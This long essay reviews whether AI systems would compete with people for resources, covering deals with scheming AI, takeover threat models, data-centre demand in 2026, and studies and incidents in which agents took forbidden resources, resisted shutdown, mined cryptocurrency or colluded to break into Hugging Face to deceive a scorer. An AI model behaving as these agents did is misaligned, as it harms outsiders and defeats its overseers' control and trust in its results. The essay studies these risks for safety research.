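*Making deals with early schemers*, published in June 2025 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, imagines a company that deploys an AI with unintended goals. The AI never attempts a takeover, because its chances never look good enough, so nobody discovers what it wants. In December 2028 the company deploys a more capable successor, which eventually leads to a takeover. The essay argues that a deal with the first AI could have prevented this, either by revealing the problem in time or by getting more safety work out of the AI.

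In March 2026, Alex Mallen proposed a simpler approach in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, in which developers give an AI almost anything it wants that takes little to provide, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. For instance, if it wants a high score from the program that grades its work, they can give it one without changing the model that customers use. Mallen compares such wants to hunger. Almost anyone would lie or steal if there were no other way to eat, so stable societies make sure people can get food honestly.

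To set the reward, developers would offer the AI a choice between receiving it for certain and a 99 per cent chance of whatever it wants most among things that take few resources to provide. They would adjust the reward until the AI was indifferent between the two. In theory, an AI that wanted only such things would then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were more than 99 per cent of the chance it gave the developers of keeping their promise. If it thought they were 90 per cent likely to keep it, the threshold would be about 89 per cent.

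This could backfire if the AI also had ambitious goals that it kept hidden. In Mallen's example, 90 per cent of an AI's motives are easy to satisfy and 10 per cent are ambitious. Once developers have satisfied the easy ones, the ambitious ones have much more influence over what the AI does. A satisfied AI might also work less hard, though developers could test for that before relying on it.

It may be difficult to find out what an AI wants. When Mallen tried a version of the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of this kind, although in one of two attempts it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity. Two short conversations can't show whether the model had no such preferences or was unwilling to reveal them.

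### What training produces

Nobody knows whether training tends to produce goals that level off. Many training tasks give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Although this looks like a limited goal, a machine trained this way might come to want only to solve the present problem, or to solve as many problems as possible, and its behaviour in training could be the same in both cases. Such tasks don't teach an attitude to risk either. As Forethought points out, when only two results are possible, every agent maximises its chance of the better one, whatever the shape of its utility function.

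One reason to expect open-ended goals is that resources help with many training tasks. Another is that more tasks may come to allow degrees of success, as Forethought expects. A business run for profit, for example, can nearly always make more.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that present models often stop work early and claim to have finished, mostly on larger or more difficult tasks. An insatiable machine would be unlikely to do this, but the behaviour doesn't show that the models' goals can be satisfied. A model that had learned to make its work look good would behave the same way, and might seek more resources if they helped its work look better.

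Before training, the Qwen model may have been multiplying prizes by probabilities, as textbooks teach, without any desire for the prizes. Its 2 per cent rate of cooperation therefore does not establish that models naturally favour unlimited gains.

The experiments suggest that training can change a model's attitude to gambles quite easily. Forethought cites a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues in which 32 examples made GPT-4o choose cautiously and describe itself as cautious. If so few examples are enough, later training on open-ended tasks might undo the change just as easily.

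## Which human resources a machine would want, and when that means conflict

Even a machine with an open-ended goal would have a use for only some of the things people want. Much of what people value follows from the fact that they eat, breathe, raise children and live in groups, and a machine does none of this.

The table below assumes a machine that runs on electronic hardware much like today's and has no special interest in people. A machine with a goal like CelestAI's would want the people themselves.

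| Resource | Why people want it | Use to a machine | Possible substitutes for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Fuels and builds the body | Almost none, though it burns | Any other fuel, or sunlight |
| Oxygen | Releases energy from food | Burns fuel, but also corrodes metal | Solar or nuclear power |
| Fresh water | Drinking, washing, growing crops | Cooling and chip-making, but moisture damages circuits | Sea water or air for cooling |
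| Land | Homes, farms, territory | Sites, sunlight, mines | The sea bed, the Moon, orbit |
| Energy | Heating, cooking, transport, industry | Everything it does | Sources beyond the Earth |
| Metals | Tools, buildings, vehicles | Hardware, cables, robots | Asteroids |
| Chips | Phones, cars, computers | Thinking | None at present |
| Money | Buys most other things | The same, while people accept it | Theft, or making things itself |
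| Status | Allies, partners, influence | Little, except that trust brings access | Stolen passwords, force |
| Company | Affection, safety, family | None | None needed |
| Human labour | Care, services, goods | Repairs, construction, chip-making | Robots, once they are good enough |

Oxygen is the clearest example of something people need but a machine might prefer to avoid. In 2018 Microsoft filled a container of more than 800 servers with dry nitrogen, sealed it and sank it off Orkney, in Scotland. Over the next two years, the servers failed at about one eighth the rate of similar ones on land. The engineers suspected that this was partly because the nitrogen prevented corrosion and partly because nobody was there to bump into the equipment.

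A machine would have little reason to strip the oxygen from the air. The atmosphere holds about 10¹⁸ kilograms of it, and burning every living thing on Earth would use up less than 1 per cent. A machine that needed to keep oxygen away from its parts could far more easily seal them in a box filled with nitrogen.

A machine would have no use for food, but it might want farmland for solar power. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day. At average yields, wheat stores roughly 0.14 per cent of that energy in its grain, so feeding one person on bread alone takes about 600 square metres. Solar panels covering the same area and converting 20 per cent of the light would supply an average of 14 kilowatts, enough to run 20 Nvidia H100 chips.

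The plants and animals themselves would be worth much less. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, citing Freitas, estimate that living matter holds about 100 million joules of chemical energy per square metre of land, equal to only ten days of sunlight. Over time, a machine seeking energy would gain far more from the land than from anything living on it.

A machine would need water mainly to carry away heat. Evaporating a litre absorbs about 2.4 million joules, so an H100 chip cooled entirely by evaporation would use about 25 litres a day, roughly ten times what a person drinks. But sea water, cold air or a sealed loop of coolant could cool it instead.

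Money and human labour are useful to a machine only while it depends on people. A dollar is worth nothing once nobody will accept it. A machine that needs staff for its power stations and chip factories has a reason to keep them alive, but that reason weakens as robots take over the work.

### When wanting the same thing leads to conflict

Two parties can want the same thing without conflict. A thousand machines can read the same book, because copying a file takes nothing from anyone. Conflict becomes possible when one party's use leaves less for the other and there isn't enough for both at that place and time. For example, two parties could compete for this year's chips even if more factories might satisfy everyone in ten years.

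Humans and a machine can also come into conflict when they need none of the same resources. A machine that gave off enough waste heat on the Earth's surface would make the planet dangerously hot, even if it got all its power from fusion reactors that nobody else wanted.

A shortage doesn't have to lead to force either, since the machine might buy what it needs, wait, or find a substitute. Its choice depends on the time and resources each option would take and on whether its goal gives any weight to the people affected. Optimists argue that leaving people alone, or trading with them, would be the better choice for almost any machine.

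### Plenty of room elsewhere

In *AI's Will Save Us All*, the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler (2015) sees no reason for violence between people and machines. He points out that humans can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, while machines would have the entire universe. He expects them to leave the Earth for good, as most of our ancestors left the East African Rift Valley.

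Physics partly supports him. Lifting a kilogram from the Earth's surface and out of its gravity takes at least 63 million joules, while lifting it off an asteroid ten kilometres across takes about 20 joules, not counting the energy needed to travel between orbits. A machine that already had an industry in space would therefore use a lot of energy if it took its raw materials from the Earth. Solar panels in space can also avoid night and cloud.

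But it would have to build that industry first, and if it started on Earth, humans would already control the nearest mines, power stations and chip factories. Tipler's comparison with the Rift Valley is not very reassuring either, because an expanding population can take new territory and still keep the old. Millions of people still live in the Rift Valley, and the descendants of those who left have occupied nearly every other habitable place, often displacing whatever lived there before.

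Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that richer sources elsewhere would protect the Earth only if taking its resources as well would use up more than it gained. A machine with only a few probes might send them all to richer places and ignore the Earth for centuries. If the probes could copy themselves, it would have enough to send some to the Earth too.

The online essay *On Eating the Sun* calls the Sun the most "nutritious" thing within reach, because it is only eight light-minutes away and contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. Lloyd's limits on computing rise with mass, so a machine that wanted as much computing as possible would have a use for the whole star. Taking the Sun would kill nearly everything on Earth, even if the machine ignored the planet itself.

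Tipler also expects machines to be peaceful because science depends on the free exchange of ideas between individuals. That may be true of human science, but a machine that could do research by itself, or with its own copies, would not need anyone else's goodwill.

### What trade protects

Other optimists think machines would trade with people because the machines would gain more from trading than from fighting. Benson-Tilsen and Soares attribute versions of this view to Hall (2007) and Waser (2008). Hall appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

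Suppose a machine can write 100 programs or do 10 repairs in an hour, while a person can do only one program or one repair. A repair takes the machine as long as writing ten programs, but takes the person only as long as writing one, so both gain by trading five programs for each repair. If the person does eight repairs in a day, they receive 40 programs instead of the eight they could have written themselves. The machine spends 24 minutes writing those 40 programs instead of 48 minutes doing the repairs.

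In a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky gives a similar example with two countries that make hot dogs and buns. Trade cuts one country's work from 26 hours to 25 and the other's from 50 to 45. He accepts the principle but points out that the arithmetic assumes both parties will continue to exist. It covers only ways of dividing the work, not what the stronger party could gain by taking the resources the weaker one lives on.

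The repair example shows how much that omission can matter. Suppose the person lives on bread from 600 square metres of wheat, and the machine runs on a single H100. If the machine had 20 more chips, it could power them with solar panels on the field and gain 480 hours of work a day. Trading with the person saves it 24 minutes. Even if the person accepted one program per repair, the least that would make the trade worthwhile, the machine would save only about 43 minutes, so the field would be worth more than 600 times as much to it as the trade.

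These work rates are invented, but the gap would remain even if they were wrong by a factor of a hundred. The result would change if the person could do something essential that the machine could not, or if the machine would lose more than it gained by seizing the field, for instance because other people fought back.

The weaker party can also lose even if no one takes anything from it. Yudkowsky mentions horses, which went to glue factories after cars arrived. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull carts as well as before, but their work was often worth less than the hay they ate.

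Unlike a horse, a person may own the field. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, 14 kilowatts is worth about $17 a day, so the owner could rent out the land for half that and easily buy a day's food. A more productive machine could therefore make landowners richer, although food prices would rise if too many fields were covered with panels, and people without land would suffer. But the owner can collect rent only while someone can enforce the claim. Comparative advantage assumes property rights, and a machine stronger than every court and army would not have to respect them. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the European conquest of the Americas, where the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land.

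### Fourteen milliseconds of sunlight

Yudkowsky's essay is mainly a reply to people who think the Solar System is so large that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. A machine that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, as in a Matrioshka brain, could leave a gap for the Earth and lose only about 14 milliseconds' worth of sunlight a year. Without the gap, waste heat from the collectors could still warm the planet, but plants cannot grow on infrared light.

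Yudkowsky compares this to asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77.18, which is the same fraction of a $170 billion fortune. Having $170 billion doesn't give Arnault a reason to hand over the money, and a machine that doesn't care about the Earth would do slightly worse by leaving the gap and get nothing in return. The sunlight that reaches the Earth is a tiny fraction of the Sun's output, but it carries about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, thousands of times as much power as humanity uses.

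This is a sound reply to the claim that size alone would protect us. Yudkowsky allows that the answer would be different if the machine had "some fondness" for something on Earth that needs sunlight, but he says the Solar System wouldn't need to be large in that case. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts could keep everyone alive. That is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and the Sun emits a year's worth of it in 66 billionths of a second. Both figures leave out the energy lost in turning sunlight into food.

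His critics can use this concession to argue that even a very slight concern for people would lead a machine to spare the Earth, because it would give up so little sunlight by doing so. Suppose a machine's score is the fraction of the Sun's output it uses, plus w points if it leaves the Earth its sunlight. It scores 1 if it uses everything and 1 − 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ + w if it leaves the Earth's share. It therefore leaves that share whenever w is greater than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one part in two billion.

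Yudkowsky thinks a machine would be unlikely to have any particular concern by chance. Arnault couldn't afford three billion random things at $77 each, and there are many more possible things than that. But training doesn't produce concerns at random, any more than it does goals. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people and what is good or bad for them, so a trace of concern for people is much more likely than a trace of concern for one particular pebble. Nobody knows how likely such concern is, or whether it would survive further training.

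Yudkowsky's explanation of why a machine would want the whole Sun is compatible with such a concern. He suggests that training might produce a messy goal with a hundred parts, at least one of which could always be better satisfied with a little more energy. If so, another part might involve people.

A machine that cared slightly about humans might still not preserve the Earth as we know it. It could keep a few thousand people in something like a zoo, or change them into a version it liked better. It might also want people gone. If it saw a one-in-a-million chance that it would lose everything to a free humanity, perhaps because people built a rival, w would have to be above about one millionth for it to leave people free. That is about 2,000 times the threshold for sunlight alone. The machine could reduce the risk by watching people closely instead of killing them, but they would no longer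 be free.

The sunlight argument also requires at least one machine that wants the whole Sun rather than a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky expects commercial pressure to produce one. If an AI escaped into the woods with a single solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, its makers would regard it as a failure and build another. He adds that the most profitable AI works tenaciously on difficult problems, and that if one company stopped at an easygoing machine, its competitors would keep going.

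This is a good reason to expect machines to be tenacious, but a tenacious machine need not have an unlimited appetite for resources. Yudkowsky's own example, the chess program Stockfish, fights for every pawn but stops when the game is over.

### Electricity, water and memory chips in 2026

Data centres already compete with people for some of the resources in the table. Their electricity demand rose by 17 per cent in 2025, while global electricity demand rose by 3 per cent, according to the International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025, even with tightening bottlenecks*. Gruppo TIM's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), a digest of the agency's findings, gives a rise of 50 per cent for data centres dedicated to AI.

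The agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026* projects that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, an average of 114 gigawatts. This is twice as much as now, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the agency is tracking 93 large AI sites. Their estimated capacity reached 17 gigawatts in September 2026, ten times as much as two years earlier.

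Higher demand doesn't always leave other customers worse off. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, the agency has not yet found a clear relationship between data centre growth and electricity prices. A data centre can lower other people's bills if it uses spare capacity and pays its share of the costs, but their bills go up if the grid needs expensive upgrades and the grid operator spreads the cost over all its customers.

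The dispute has been especially sharp in Texas. By the summer of 2026, large users had asked to connect 474 gigawatts of new demand to the state's main grid, about 90 per cent of it for data centres. The grid's record peak demand, set on 22 July, was 91 gigawatts. Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit on 3 August, after some data centres failed to answer a state survey of their water and power use (POWER, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, 2026). The grid operator, ERCOT, stopped approving new connections for data centres of 75 megawatts or more.

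Much of the demand in the queue may never arrive. In September ERCOT conditionally put projects totalling 66 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 302 gigawatts from its first group study, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. The state's chief utility regulator had already said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centres on 21 September. Regulators were issuing them again by 16 November, but as of 28 November there was no public sign that the pause on grid connections had ended.

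Water was part of the dispute too. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) reports that the audit asks how much water each site will use, and how far it will reuse water or rely on cooling that doesn't draw on local supplies. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* describes opposition from both Democrats and Republicans, who worried about drought, pollution and the stability of the grid. Abbott lost his bid for re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws.

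Chips are harder to replace than water. The International Energy Agency lists memory chips, advanced chip packaging and power equipment among the shortages slowing data centre construction, and expects these shortages to last for years. Phones and home computers need memory too. In December 2025 the manufacturer Micron said it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand, citing growing demand from AI data centres.

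All of this demand comes from companies, so it is not evidence of what machines want. Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and the agency expects that figure to rise by another 75 per cent in 2026. They are spending this much because they expect customers to pay for AI. A data centre that streams films also needs electricity and cooling, so needing these resources does not imply wanting them. People could therefore face serious shortages because of AI even if no machine ever had a goal of its own.

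Texas could make these companies wait because they needed a grid connection that the state could refuse. A machine with its own goals would face the same obstacle as long as it depended on the grid.

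## What AI agents have done about resources so far

Some AI agents have already taken money, computing power or access that nobody gave them, in experiments and in a few real incidents.

An agent that takes extra processors while fixing a program may need them to finish the job. It may instead be pursuing an aim that nobody gave it, such as earning money or staying switched on. Or it may be imitating a character, because its situation resembles stories in which a machine takes whatever it can reach. Omohundro's argument covers the first two cases, and his chess robot, which robs banks to carry out the task its owner set, is an example of the first. An agent imitating a character, by contrast, might take resources it has no use for.

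Experiments can partly separate these explanations. An agent that takes a resource because it is useful should leave it alone once it becomes useless. An imitator should behave differently when the same choice is presented with a different story. What the agent does with the resource afterwards also matters, because an agent that takes only what its task requires is not hoarding.

### Starving agents on a grid

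Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, let language models control creatures on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving used two units of energy and standing still used one. Some squares held 50 units. Creatures that ran out of energy died. A creature could share energy, reproduce, or kill another creature and take its energy. The prompt listed these options without setting a goal. Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

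When energy was plentiful, the agents reproduced without any instruction to do so. Agents run by GPT-4.1-mini settled down once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit, while those run by GPT-4o kept exploring.

In the harshest test, two creatures stood side by side with 20 units each and no other energy on the grid. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, and two Gemini 2.5 models attacked in 50 per cent. The Claude and GPT-4.1 models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials. Killing the other creature gained the attacker 20 units at most, enough to live for only about 20 more turns.

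Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7 per cent. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that its earlier attacks may therefore reflect a genuine survival instinct, though they also trace the behaviour to what people have written about survival. Imitation of human writing explains the drop at least as well, because energy was equally useful in both versions and only the fictional framing changed. The prompt also told the agents that they could "attack and kill" others for energy, then asked for their thoughts and feelings, and human writing contains many scenes of starving people attacking one another.

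The published figures are consistent with six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks in six trials to one in six, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in twelve.

In another test, the agents were told to fetch treasure from beyond a poisoned area. GPT-4o complied in every trial with a safe path, but in only a third of those where it had to cross the poison. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time, although it had killed for energy in half of the earlier trials. A single survival instinct would not easily explain both results.

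### Results that depend on the wording

In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues introduced InstrumentalEval, a set of tests for behaviour such as self-replication and avoiding shutdown. They studied whether reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, makes the model more likely to pursue instrumental goals.

Scores on InstrumentalEval depend heavily on the prompt. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-30B, a model anyone can download, showed the behaviour being tested in 81.69 per cent of cases when a short addition to the prompt encouraged it, but in only 2.82 per cent when the addition discouraged it. The higher figure mostly measures obedience, so it is poor evidence that the model had an aim of its own. The lower figure is encouraging for developers, but the paper points out that a model this easy for them to steer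 is also easy for attackers to steer.

Unclear instructions can produce the same confusion. In 2025 Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish found that models working on simple maths problems often sabotaged attempts to shut them down. Rajamanoharan and Nanda replied that ambiguous instructions might be responsible. If a model is told to finish a set of problems and also to allow a shutdown, the instructions may not make clear which comes first. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, accept that ambiguity and sensitivity to wording can explain much of that behaviour. They also call InstrumentalEval narrow, and they designed their own tests to avoid these problems.

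### Shortcuts at work

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave ten models seven office-like tasks on a simulated computer. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. Three shortcuts involved taking resources: moving credits from another team's budget, running a job on an account with a larger allowance of AI chips, and drawing on a restricted reserve to make an audit balance. The others included switching off cost controls and tampering with a machine's shutdown.

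The prompts did not mention the shortcuts, so agents had to find them, and the rules about using them, in files and tools. Each task came in eight versions, which changed one or two conditions at a time, and each model tried every version three times, for a total of 210 runs per version. For six of the eight versions, the table shows the number of runs in which the agent took the shortcut.

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
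|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut | 4 |
| Rules forbid it, and the task is critical | 4 |
| Rules are vague | 14 |
| Rules allow it, and it helps | 17 |
| Rules allow it, but it doesn't help | 1 |
| Rules forbid it, and the official procedure cannot succeed | 37 |

The fall from 17 to 1 is good evidence that usefulness matters. The rules allowed the shortcut in both versions, so neither disobedience nor confusion about permission can explain the difference. Telling the agents that success was critical had no effect, which counts against the idea that they were responding to dramatic language.

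The agents also seem to have taken resources to complete their tasks. In one run where the official procedure could not succeed, the model GLM-5.1 first reduced its own team's costs as far as was safe. It was still 500 credits short, so it moved exactly that amount from another team without the finance department's approval. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortage, reported it, and left the task unfinished. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the records of all the shortcuts and confirmed 83 as attempts to complete the task. In 74 of these, the agent had tried the official procedure first.

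Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent, including 18 in which the rules allowed it. Two Gemini models took it in 57 of those 86 runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. Most of the shortcuts came from three tasks, including the one with another team's credits. Four others, including those with the chip allowance and the restricted reserve, together produced only 13.

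These low rates come from short tasks with no real consequences, so they don't measure how often deployed agents break rules. They do show that an agent can take forbidden resources just because it is trying to finish its work. In a small follow-up, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs on tasks whose official procedure could not succeed. Reminding them of the rules cut this to four, and so did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. If an agent wanted the credits for its own purposes, a way to report the problem should have made less difference.

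### Orders to stop

Running time is a resource too, since an agent that ignores an order to stop keeps using its owner's computers. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by inserting a shutdown request partway through records of unfinished work. The six kinds of request included a plain order to stop and a message that other systems had failed and needed the resources. Before responding, the model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator.

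Across 63,000 tests, models failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on bug-fixing tasks, 3.6 per cent on command-line tasks, and 1.4 per cent in recorded sessions with software developers. The highest rate for any model was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks.

In an earlier set of runs, the models could not check who had sent the request. Non-compliance averaged about 17 per cent across the models on the command-line tasks and 7 per cent on the bug-fixing tasks. Anthropic's Fable 5 refused or ignored 23 per cent of the requests on the command-line tasks, but none when it could check the signature.

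Some of this resistance was probably caution about forged orders. When the researchers hid a shutdown request in a file or search result, where no real operator would put it, Fable 5 stopped in only one of 32 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed genuine requests, stopped in 26. A low rate of resistance is therefore not always a good sign, because a model that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage.

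Doubt about the sender can't explain every failure to stop. Some models confirmed that the request was genuine and still did not stop, although this happened in fewer than 1 per cent of all tests in each setting. Kimi K3 checked a request and then asked for a delay because its repair was "complete and unsubmitted". When told to stop because it had almost used up its budget, the same model decided to work faster.

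On the command-line tasks, 39 per cent of the non-compliant responses called the request suspicious and 22 per cent put the task first. In the sessions with developers, 18.5 per cent agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing, which looks more like a mistake than resistance. On the bug-fixing tasks, about half gave no reason. A model's stated reason may not be its real one, but most of the stated reasons were about the work or the request. The models that resisted seem mainly to have done so to gain time to finish, and the paper does not list survival for its own sake among the main reasons.

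### A training agent that mined cryptocurrency

Outside planned tests, the clearest case of an agent using resources for something its task did not need comes from the training of ROME, a coding agent linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by its developers, reports that early one morning a security system flagged suspicious traffic from the agent's training servers. The developers first suspected an intruder or a faulty setting, but the alerts continued, and their timing matched episodes in which the agent was running code.

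The agent had been using AI chips to mine cryptocurrency, which means performing calculations for a chance to earn digital coins. Its tasks neither included mining nor required it. The mining took chips away from training and raised the developers' costs.

The developers call the behaviour an instrumental side effect of training, but they do not identify a goal that the coins would have served, or say whether the agent earned any, who would have received them, or what happened to them. An agent with a programming task in a closed test environment has no obvious use for cryptocurrency. It might have been pursuing some further aim, or trying out commands and reproducing a kind of program that often appears in writing about misused servers. The incident shows that an agent can take computing power without being asked, but not that this agent wanted wealth.

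### The attack on Hugging Face

In a much larger incident in July 2026, hundreds of agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. It later let outside investigators examine records from the period. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August.

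About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased OpenAI research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. OpenAI had earlier explained the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the weakness they were supposed to exploit could not give them the proof of success they needed. They had already worked out what that proof should look like, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI wasn't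 running that check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

This resembles the problem of the machine that keeps checking that it has made 1,000 paperclips. Passing a test is also a limited goal, and the agents already had what they needed to pass. They kept seeking access because they were unsure whether their answers would count.

Along the way, the agents acquired login details, wider access to the internet, and places to run programs outside the test. They posted much of this for the others to use and used it for the same project, so METR's account contains little evidence of hoarding. One agent directing many others hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the targets of its test. It appeared to lose interest when the others found no connection, though its record ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of time. Most of the leading agents stopped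 running early on 12 July, so nobody knows what they would have done with their access if they had succeeded.

Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own runs but would inform the group. One had a large budget left but believed that the scorer would reject its answer. After others pressed it to take part, it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It valued more running time only if that could still lead to a passing score, so it was easier to persuade than an agent with a strong wish to keep running would have been.

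Unclear instructions are a poor excuse for the attack. The agents knew they were supposed to use one particular weakness, and METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. But they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions, and a researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate during some of their training. That could explain why so many joined in, although METR did not investigate it.

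METR based its account of the motive on about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. Most were extremely long, so the investigators had to leave much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They warned that the model was often unreliable and might have described the agents too charitably. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR said that nothing important to the conclusions had been removed except where noted.

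The incident is the best evidence so far that agents with an ordinary assigned goal can seek resources together on a large scale and harm outsiders in the process. It is much weaker evidence of an unlimited appetite for resources. The agents sought access to Hugging Face's computers to help them pass a test, and nothing in METR's account suggests that they sought it as an end in itself.

### Whether models learn it from stories

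In their messages, the agents called themselves a "collective", and one asked another whether it would accept "permadeath", a term from video games. Language models learn from text that includes both fiction and technical warnings about AI. In 2025 Alex Turner, who had earlier led the work on why optimal plans tend to keep options open, argued that such text might help cause the behaviour it describes, which he called self-fulfilling misalignment. A model trained on many accounts of treacherous machines may learn to associate AI with treachery, and then behave that way when a user tells it that it is an AI.

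Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training small language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. One version was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most documents about AI, along with those that negatively portrayed intelligent non-human characters such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of artificial documents, which showed AI systems behaving either badly or well in high-stakes situations.

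The researchers then asked each model what it would do as an AI assistant in 4,174 imaginary situations. Each question offered one acceptable action and one misaligned action, meaning one its developers would not want, such as acquiring resources, deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. The artificial documents described situations similar to those in about two thirds of the questions. The researchers kept the other third out of the documents to see whether any effect would carry over to those questions.

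| Training text | Misaligned choices, similar situations in the added documents | Misaligned choices, situations kept out of them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Added documents on badly behaved AI | 51 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Added documents on well-behaved AI | 9 per cent | 6 per cent |

Removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices by 14 to 18 percentage points, and adding good examples reduced them by 34 to 36. Adding bad examples had a much smaller effect, which disappeared on questions the documents didn't cover. A model answering at random would score 50 per cent, so a model that scored 51 had not necessarily learned to prefer the misaligned action.

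The models then went through further training to make them helpful and safe. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time on the first set of questions, compared with 9 per cent for the model whose training had included text about well-behaved AI. But the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct, so removing every portrayal of badly behaved AI from the training text might not be the best remedy.

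The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fiction, because the filter removed news, research and safety warnings along with stories, and the artificial documents included research papers and lectures as well as science fiction and film plots. The main scores also combine resource-seeking with deception and other behaviour. The models were far smaller than current commercial models, and they answered two-option questions instead of taking actions. Their later training was also simpler, without the reinforcement learning that rewards agents for finishing long tasks. If that kind of training favours resource-seeking, better stories in the training text might not be enough to prevent it.

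In February 2026, Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic published *The Persona Selection Model*, on why AI assistants might behave like humans. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite it for the possibility that role-play is a deep feature of these models, not just a response to dramatic prompts. If so, realistic tests would reduce role-play without removing it, because the helpful assistant would also be a character.

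A model imitating a greedy machine from a story might also ignore a useless shortcut, because such machines usually take things that help them. The fall from 17 shortcuts to 1 in the office tasks shows that the agents responded to usefulness, but it doesn't show whether they learned this from stories, from other human writing, or from rewards in training. To find out, researchers would need to train capable agents on different stories and then give them the same real tasks.
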